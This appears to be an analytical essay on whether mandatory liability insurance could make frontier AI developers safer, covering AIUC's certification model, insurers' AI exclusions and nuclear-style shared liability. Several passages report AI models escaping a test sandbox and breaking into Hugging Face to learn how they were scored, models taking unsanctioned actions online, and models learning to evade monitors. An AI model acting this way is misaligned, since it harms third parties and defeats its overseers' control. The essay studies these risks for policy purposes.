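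The NHBC's insurance probably put some of its money at stake, but much less than the harm a fire could do. Its warranties mainly pay to repair defects in homes and don't compensate people for deaths in a fire. For homes that its own inspectors approved, they have also covered some breaches of building regulations that endangered residents, which could include unsafe walls. The inquiry found that by August 2014 the NHBC knew it was open to criticism and "possibly claims" for accepting K15. Those could have been claims on its warranties or lawsuits for negligence.

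A comparison within the same industry is also discouraging. The British Board of Agrément, which certified building products for their manufacturers, gave K15 a certificate in 2008 without obtaining any test data on it, and for years let Kingspan dictate what the certificate said about fire. The NHBC at least questioned K15 and asked for evidence, but when Kingspan failed to provide it, the NHBC put its customers first, much as the Board had.

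The NHBC case is a serious warning for Weil, though not a fair test of his plan. The NHBC competed with inspectors who didn't have to insure the buildings they approved, so a builder could avoid a strict insurer by using one of them. Under Weil's mandate, a developer could only switch to another insurer that would have to pay for the same harm. The policy would also have to cover injuries to outsiders, which the NHBC's warranties did not. The warning still matters because no cladding fire on that scale had happened in Britain, and a remote chance of claims did not outweigh the certainty of annoying customers.

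### The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combines several of these roles. It describes its work as "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents" in an announcement by Fieldguide (2026), a company whose agent it had certified. AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic.

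AIUC wrote a standard called AIUC-1 for businesses that sell AI agents, such as customer-service bots. It has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, an accredited auditor has to examine the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent has to withstand thousands of hostile prompts before it gets a certificate. AIUC updates the standard every quarter and retests agents every quarter between annual audits, which is sensible given how fast AI changes.

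Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. It gathers the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The business seeking certification chooses the auditor. According to a vendor's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, auditors may not also help a client prepare, and Schellman advertises that it does only assessments, not consulting. These rules prevent an auditor from checking its own advice, but it may still want the client's business next year.

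AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this arrangement to credit ratings that issuers pay for. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser adds that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a business can decide which of its products to submit. A company with one well-guarded agent and four poorly guarded ones could certify only the first and advertise the certificate.

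AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a bad certificate, because claims would follow. Kvist said in The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) that the people to trust with estimating the risk are "those with skin in the game". He told VentureBeat that insurers who understate a risk end up paying for it and going out of business.

The strength of this answer depends on who carries the risk, and AIUC seems to carry little of it directly. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* cites media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer and underwrites on behalf of one, with Beazley named as a partner. A podcast with one of the founders, GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), also links the insurance to Lloyd's. At its launch, AIUC claimed that other insurers backed its policies, which covered up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.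 So the first people to lose money on a carelessly issued certificate would probably be investors outside AIUC. AIUC would suffer if they stopped backing it, or if its contract made it share the losses, but the terms do not appear to be public.

AIUC presumably earns fees for certification and a commission on policies. Mindgard describes these as separate businesses, and a certified company may choose whether to buy insurance. If 100 companies held certificates and 30 were insured, a careless certificate for any of the other 70 would never lead to a claim, so AIUC would risk only its reputation on them, like any other certifier. It could strengthen its case considerably by publishing its share of the losses and insuring every agent it certifies, at least up to a small amount.

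AIUC's customers have better reasons to want a strict certificate than a frontier developer would. Its first policy for an AI agent went to ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, and covers financial losses from false answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The businesses that buy such agents would be among the first harmed by a careless certificate.

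Insuring a frontier developer would create new conflicts of interest. If AIUC covered Anthropic, one of Anthropic's founders would own part of the firm that assessed it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, also discloses that Rajiv Dattani, an AIUC co-founder, sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer. If AIUC relied on METR's evaluations, it would share a director with its main source of evidence. Such ties are common in a small field, and AIUC has disclosed this one, but a mandate would need rules on who may own and direct an insurer, as well as rules on captives.

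Kvist told The Star that governments should play a key role in regulating larger risks, such as AI's ability to help create biological weapons, and he does not claim that his company can handle those risks.

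## Whether the harms of frontier AI can be insured

An insurer has a financial reason to inspect a developer only for harms it might have to pay for. In 2026 many insurers were trying to cover fewer AI harms, and those that sold AI cover offered policies with limits much lower than a catastrophe could cost.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed with state regulators in 2026 to exclude AI from business policies, and that by April the regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Most of the filings use standard wording that became available in January. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could let it refuse to defend a company merely because the person suing had mentioned AI. In July, Verisk, whose subsidiary writes the standard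 forms, confirmed that it was also considering exclusions for AI agents.

Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Many policies still cover AI without mentioning it, which insurers call *silent cover*. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that insurers have mostly not priced this risk. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, writes that conventional policies may contain more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. They have some reason for suspicion, because AIUC led the research for *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, though the paper's 37 authors also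 include Weil and staff of large insurers.

Silent cover may compensate victims, but an insurer that hasn't noticed a risk won't inspect anyone because of it.

CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing from it, since many businesses can't do what they can't insure. It cites a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That figure exaggerates the gap, because a business usually holds several policies and doesn't need all eight to cover a patent claim. CSIS received funding from Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers as part of the solution. Two insurance law scholars it quotes, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect worries about insurers withdrawing to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims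 and a specialised market will develop.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that the market is sorting AI risks by type. For example, some insurers advertise cover for false answers, and others for a model that becomes less accurate over time. The paper uses public materials, not the contracts themselves, and treats its count of covered risks as an upper bound.

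### What developers can buy

The new AI policies generally cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and insurers designed most of them for businesses that use AI. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that limit, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

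Even the $300 million might not be available after a catastrophe. Trout says developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for a single error, often at far less than the policy's total.

According to CSIS, the Geneva Association found that generative AI fails three of the insurance industry's nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. The largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too hard to estimate, and customers know much more about their use of AI than insurers do. Better inspection would narrow the knowledge gap, but it wouldn't give insurers enough money to pay for the largest losses.

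Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they shared data on accidents and agreed on standards. Even then, they don't expect ordinary insurance to cover the worst disasters.

### Many losses from one fault

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that it pays more than $20 million in a given year is less than 1 in 500.

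Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and a fault in it would hit them all at once. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It therefore needs access to about $1 billion instead of $20 million. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to collect about $50 million a year for them, on top of the $10 million for claims.

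Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers already know how to deal with customers who deliberately mislead investors about their AI, and engineers can redesign an agent that is easy to hijack. But an insurer can't spread its risk by finding more customers if they all depend on the same model.

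Contracts between developers and their customers make this worse. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to each customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A company that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million because of a faulty model could usually recover only $200,000 from OpenAI. The company's own insurer might pay the rest, but it can't inspect the model. OpenAI's insurer is better placed to demand an inspection but would pay little of the loss. Weil's proposed insurance mandate would therefore protect outsiders, who never agreed to such terms, more than customers.

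### How a policy limit weakens the incentive

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and its insurance pays at most $500 million. A safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Share of the loss | Average yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $10 billion | $50 million |
| The insurer | $500 million | $2.5 million |
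| A developer that can pay the rest | $9.5 billion | $47.5 million |
| A developer with only $1 billion | $1 billion | $5 million |

The safeguard is clearly worth buying for society, but the insurer can't afford to cut the premium by more than $2.5 million in return. A developer that expected to pay the remaining $9.5 billion would buy the safeguard anyway. A developer with only $1 billion would decline, because it would gain at most $7.5 million, including the discount.

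The safeguard pays for itself only if the insurer and the developer together have at least $2 billion at stake. With the $2 billion minimum policy that Trout recommends, the discount alone could be just enough to cover the cost. An insurer could also make the safeguard a condition of cover, but it would have little reason to insist if a competitor didn't.

Rarer and larger disasters weaken the incentive further. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion loss has the same average cost of $100 million a year. Halving the chance would save an insurer with a $500 million limit only $25,000 a year. A developer with $100 billion to lose would save $5 million a year, so it would decline the safeguard too.

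Rules that require insurers to hold enough capital wouldn't solve this. Trout notes that European insurers must be able to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence. A 1 in 10,000 disaster is far outside that range.

### Whether developers could pay

Trout asks whether an unexpected $20 billion liability would bankrupt a frontier developer. He chose that amount because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay, that many start-ups plausibly could not, and that OpenAI's position was unclear.

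Trout's figures are from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. In September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but by the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters. Both companies could now probably raise $20 billion even after a serious accident.

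A high valuation doesn't guarantee that a company could pay a claim, though. The valuation depends on the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe might persuade them that those profits will never come. Trout adds that much of a start-up's value lies in its software and its staff's knowledge. Creditors may struggle to sell the software, and the staff can leave for a competitor. If a disaster wiped out 90 percent of a $1.4 trillion valuation, the remaining $140 billion might cover a $20 billion claim but not a $500 billion one.

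Trout concludes that a lack of assets isn't the main reason large developers take too little care. This surprised him, because he had earlier argued, as Weil does, that it was. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

The disagreement is partly about the size of the harms. Weil also worries about far larger disasters, and compares them with COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any developer could pay. The largest developers can therefore probably pay for the harms that insurers can cover, but they are judgment-proof for the worst harms, which insurers can't cover either.

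### When insurance reduces risk

If the largest developers can pay for insurable harms themselves, the case for a mandate depends on whether insurance would make them safer. Trout starts from an ideal company that understands every risk and pays for all the harm it causes. This company already takes the right amount of care, so insurance can't make it safer. Real companies may take too little care because of competition, overconfidence or hope for a government bailout, so an insurer could improve their behaviour. But insurance makes a company safer only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

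Insurance may add little when an accident hurts a company's own customers. A chatbot that invents refund policies annoys the businesses paying for it, so its developer already has a commercial reason to fix it. That reason is weaker when the victims aren't customers. Trout gives the example of a model that, during testing, copies itself to other computers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

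Large, rare accidents of this kind are also easy for managers to neglect. A manager who expects to stay for three years has little reason to spend money preventing a disaster that may be decades away. At a start-up, falling behind a competitor is a more obvious threat to survival than a lawsuit over a catastrophe. An insurance premium makes some of the disaster's cost visible now.

Trout sees the most potential for insurance in rare catastrophes that harm third parties. That is a good argument for making insurance mandatory, but insurers have fewer proven safeguards to demand against these catastrophes than against other accidents.

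### The attack on Hugging Face

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. That can be little when an alarming accident does limited harm, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a supposedly sealed environment, with their safety restrictions turned off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, took credentials and moved through its internal systems for most of four days. METR later concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

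The main victim was Hugging Face, which had to investigate the attack, replace credentials and check its systems. CSIS reports that the agents didn't touch customer data. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI's cap on liability to its customers wouldn't apply.

Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was negligent in containing its agents, but American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. It might also sue under the federal anti-hacking law, but that law generally requires intentional access, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts when an agent acts without instructions. If the agents had shut Hugging Face down for a week, businesses that depended on it would have found it even harder to recover their lost income.

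Suppose the attack cost Hugging Face $20 million. Hugging Face's own cyber policy might have paid for the investigation, repairs and lost income, up to a limit, and its insurer could then have tried to recover the money from OpenAI. OpenAI's liability insurer would have paid only if OpenAI owed damages, no exclusion applied, and the damages exceeded the deductible. With a $25 million deductible, OpenAI would have paid the full $20 million itself. A large deductible keeps a developer careful, but an insurer could then overlook weak containment and still pay nothing for an accident like this one.

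The insurer would still have had good reason to demand better containment, because the next attack could be much more expensive.

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a complete log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for the community's defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by the time CSIS described the dispute. Liability policies generally don't cover gifts, so OpenAI would probably have had to pay for the computing power itself.

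### Shared liability for nuclear accidents

Weil proposes several ways to deal with harms too large for ordinary insurance. One is to make every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

Since January 2024, the operator of each large nuclear plant has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and these contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims for the rest.

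The industry has never had to use the second layer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million. Nuclear companies founded an institute that year to inspect one another's plants. Shared liability gave them one reason to do so, but a larger one was the danger that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power.

With only a few developers, each would have to contribute much more. Suppose five developers shared the $9.5 billion left after insurance in the earlier example, paying $1.9 billion each. For the developer that might cause the accident, the safeguard would save $9.5 million a year, plus a discount of up to $2.5 million, so it would just be worth buying. If that developer had to pay the whole $9.5 billion, the safeguard would save it up to $50 million a year. Sharing the loss helps victims but gives a rich developer less reason to be careful.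 Legislators could reduce this problem by making the responsible developer pay everything it could before the others contributed.

As in Trout's proposed mutual, the other developers would have a reason to watch the one at risk, because its safeguard would also save each of them $9.5 million a year. They would also have a reason to slow it down, because they compete with it.

CSIS recommends a layered system like this for AI, with federal money covering losses beyond what the industry's money covers. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues sketch a version with about $500 million of private cover and a shared pool in the low tens of billions.

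CSIS points out that the nuclear scheme covers plants in known places under one regulator, whereas thousands of businesses run AI models. This would make it hard to share the cost of a fault that spread through all those businesses. The problem matters less when agents escape from a developer's own test, because there are few frontier developers and investigators can usually find out whose agents they were.

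### Government money and catastrophe bonds

The federal terrorism backstop relies more on taxpayers. Congress created it with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led insurers to exclude terrorism. When the Treasury certifies an attack and losses are large enough, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's relevant premiums. The government then pays 80 percent of the insurer's further losses, until total insured losses reach $100 billion. Weil notes that Congress could choose a different cap for AI.

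The government doesn't charge insurers in advance for the TRIA backstop, although it can recover some of what it pays out through a later surcharge on policies. CSIS reports that Trout and colleagues regard TRIA as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. The backstop makes insurance easier to buy, but it gives insurers less reason to inspect the companies they cover, because taxpayers would bear most of a very large loss.

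Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government charge developers a premium for catastrophes that private insurers can't cover. Such a premium could reward safer developers, but officials would need to judge how dangerous each developer was, which Weil's plan is meant to avoid.

A backstop for AI would also need a clear definition of the events it covered. CSIS cites a dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. The two sides didn't settle until January 2024.

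AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how developers could raise money from investors through *catastrophe bonds*. Investors might put $500 million into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of the $500 million, which would go to payouts. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt.

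Investors would need a firm to estimate the risk before they bought the bonds. If the developer chose and paid that firm, the developer could shop for a low estimate.

### Damages for near misses

Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a developer nearly causes a catastrophe. The award would reflect both the harm the developer caused and the risk it took.

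In the earlier example, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an average cost of $100 million a year. If the developer also had a 1 percent chance each year of a near miss that led to a successful lawsuit, punitive damages of $10 billion would cost it $100 million a year on average. A safeguard that halved both chances would save the developer an average of $50 million a year, which equals the safeguard's value to society. If near misses were ten times as common, damages of $1 billion would have the same effect. The developer could pay these damages, whereas liability for the disaster itself would bankrupt it.

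A court would struggle to set the right award. If the real chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, an award of $10 billion would be ten times too high. In the Hugging Face case, experts would have to estimate how likely the same containment failure was to cause something far worse, and would probably disagree by much more than a factor of ten.

The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. For $20 million in compensation, that would suggest a maximum of about $180 million. Courts can sometimes consider the harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused, but the defendant would certainly appeal a $10 billion award made on that basis.

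Many states restrict insurance for punitive damages, so the developer might have to pay them alone. Punitive damages for near misses would then give the developer more reason to be careful without giving its insurer more reason to inspect. A mandate could require insurers to cover part of these damages, with a large deductible to limit moral hazard.

Large awards might also encourage developers to hide near misses. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it might have refused if their report could have cost it $10 billion. In aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers voluntarily send NASA tens of thousands of safety reports a year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS wants a similar database for AI. Legislators could require developers to report serious incidents and reserve the largest awards for cases where a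 developer hid one or ignored an earlier warning.

### Whether ordinary safeguards prevent catastrophes

Weil argues that insurers can reduce even risks they don't price, because the same precautions often prevent both ordinary accidents and catastrophes. His examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents.

The Hugging Face attack supports his argument. An insurer worried about a $500 million claim would want a properly sealed test network, and that network would also help contain an agent capable of much greater harm. Such failures are also common enough for an insurer to learn from. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety test runs.

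The precautions that reduce ordinary claims overlap less with those that prevent biological weapons. A developer can reduce ordinary claims by making its chatbot's medical answers more accurate, but this won't stop the chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen. That takes separate filters and tests by biologists. An insurer that excluded biological weapons from its coverage would have no financial reason to ask for these safeguards. Small accidents are also unlikely to provide a warning.

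Some precautions could reduce claims while leaving a serious danger in place. Suppose a developer retrains a model whenever monitoring software catches it doing something forbidden. The model might stop misbehaving, or it might learn to misbehave only where the software can't detect it. Claims would fall in both cases, so the insurer might cut the premium for a model that had become harder to control.

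Fewer small accidents can also lead people to trust a model with more important work. Trout suggests that AI's false answers have caused mostly small losses because companies hesitate to use unreliable models for critical tasks. If developers halved the error rate, a bank might let agents move money without approval. Each decision would be safer, but a single fault could do much more damage.

Trout infers from a survey of machine learning researchers that developers particularly neglect catastrophic risks. About 70 percent of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority, whether or not the question listed biased AI decisions as an example, but fewer wanted "much more" priority when the example was included. This evidence is limited, and a small change in wording can affect answers for other reasons.

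Weil's claim is therefore strongest for theft and escaped agents, and weakest for biological weapons and models that hide their behaviour. A mandate could close part of the gap by requiring insurers to check particular safeguards against biological misuse even when their policies didn't cover it. But an insurer making those checks would be in much the same position as a hired auditor, because it would earn a fee and wouldn't have to pay a claim if the safeguards failed.
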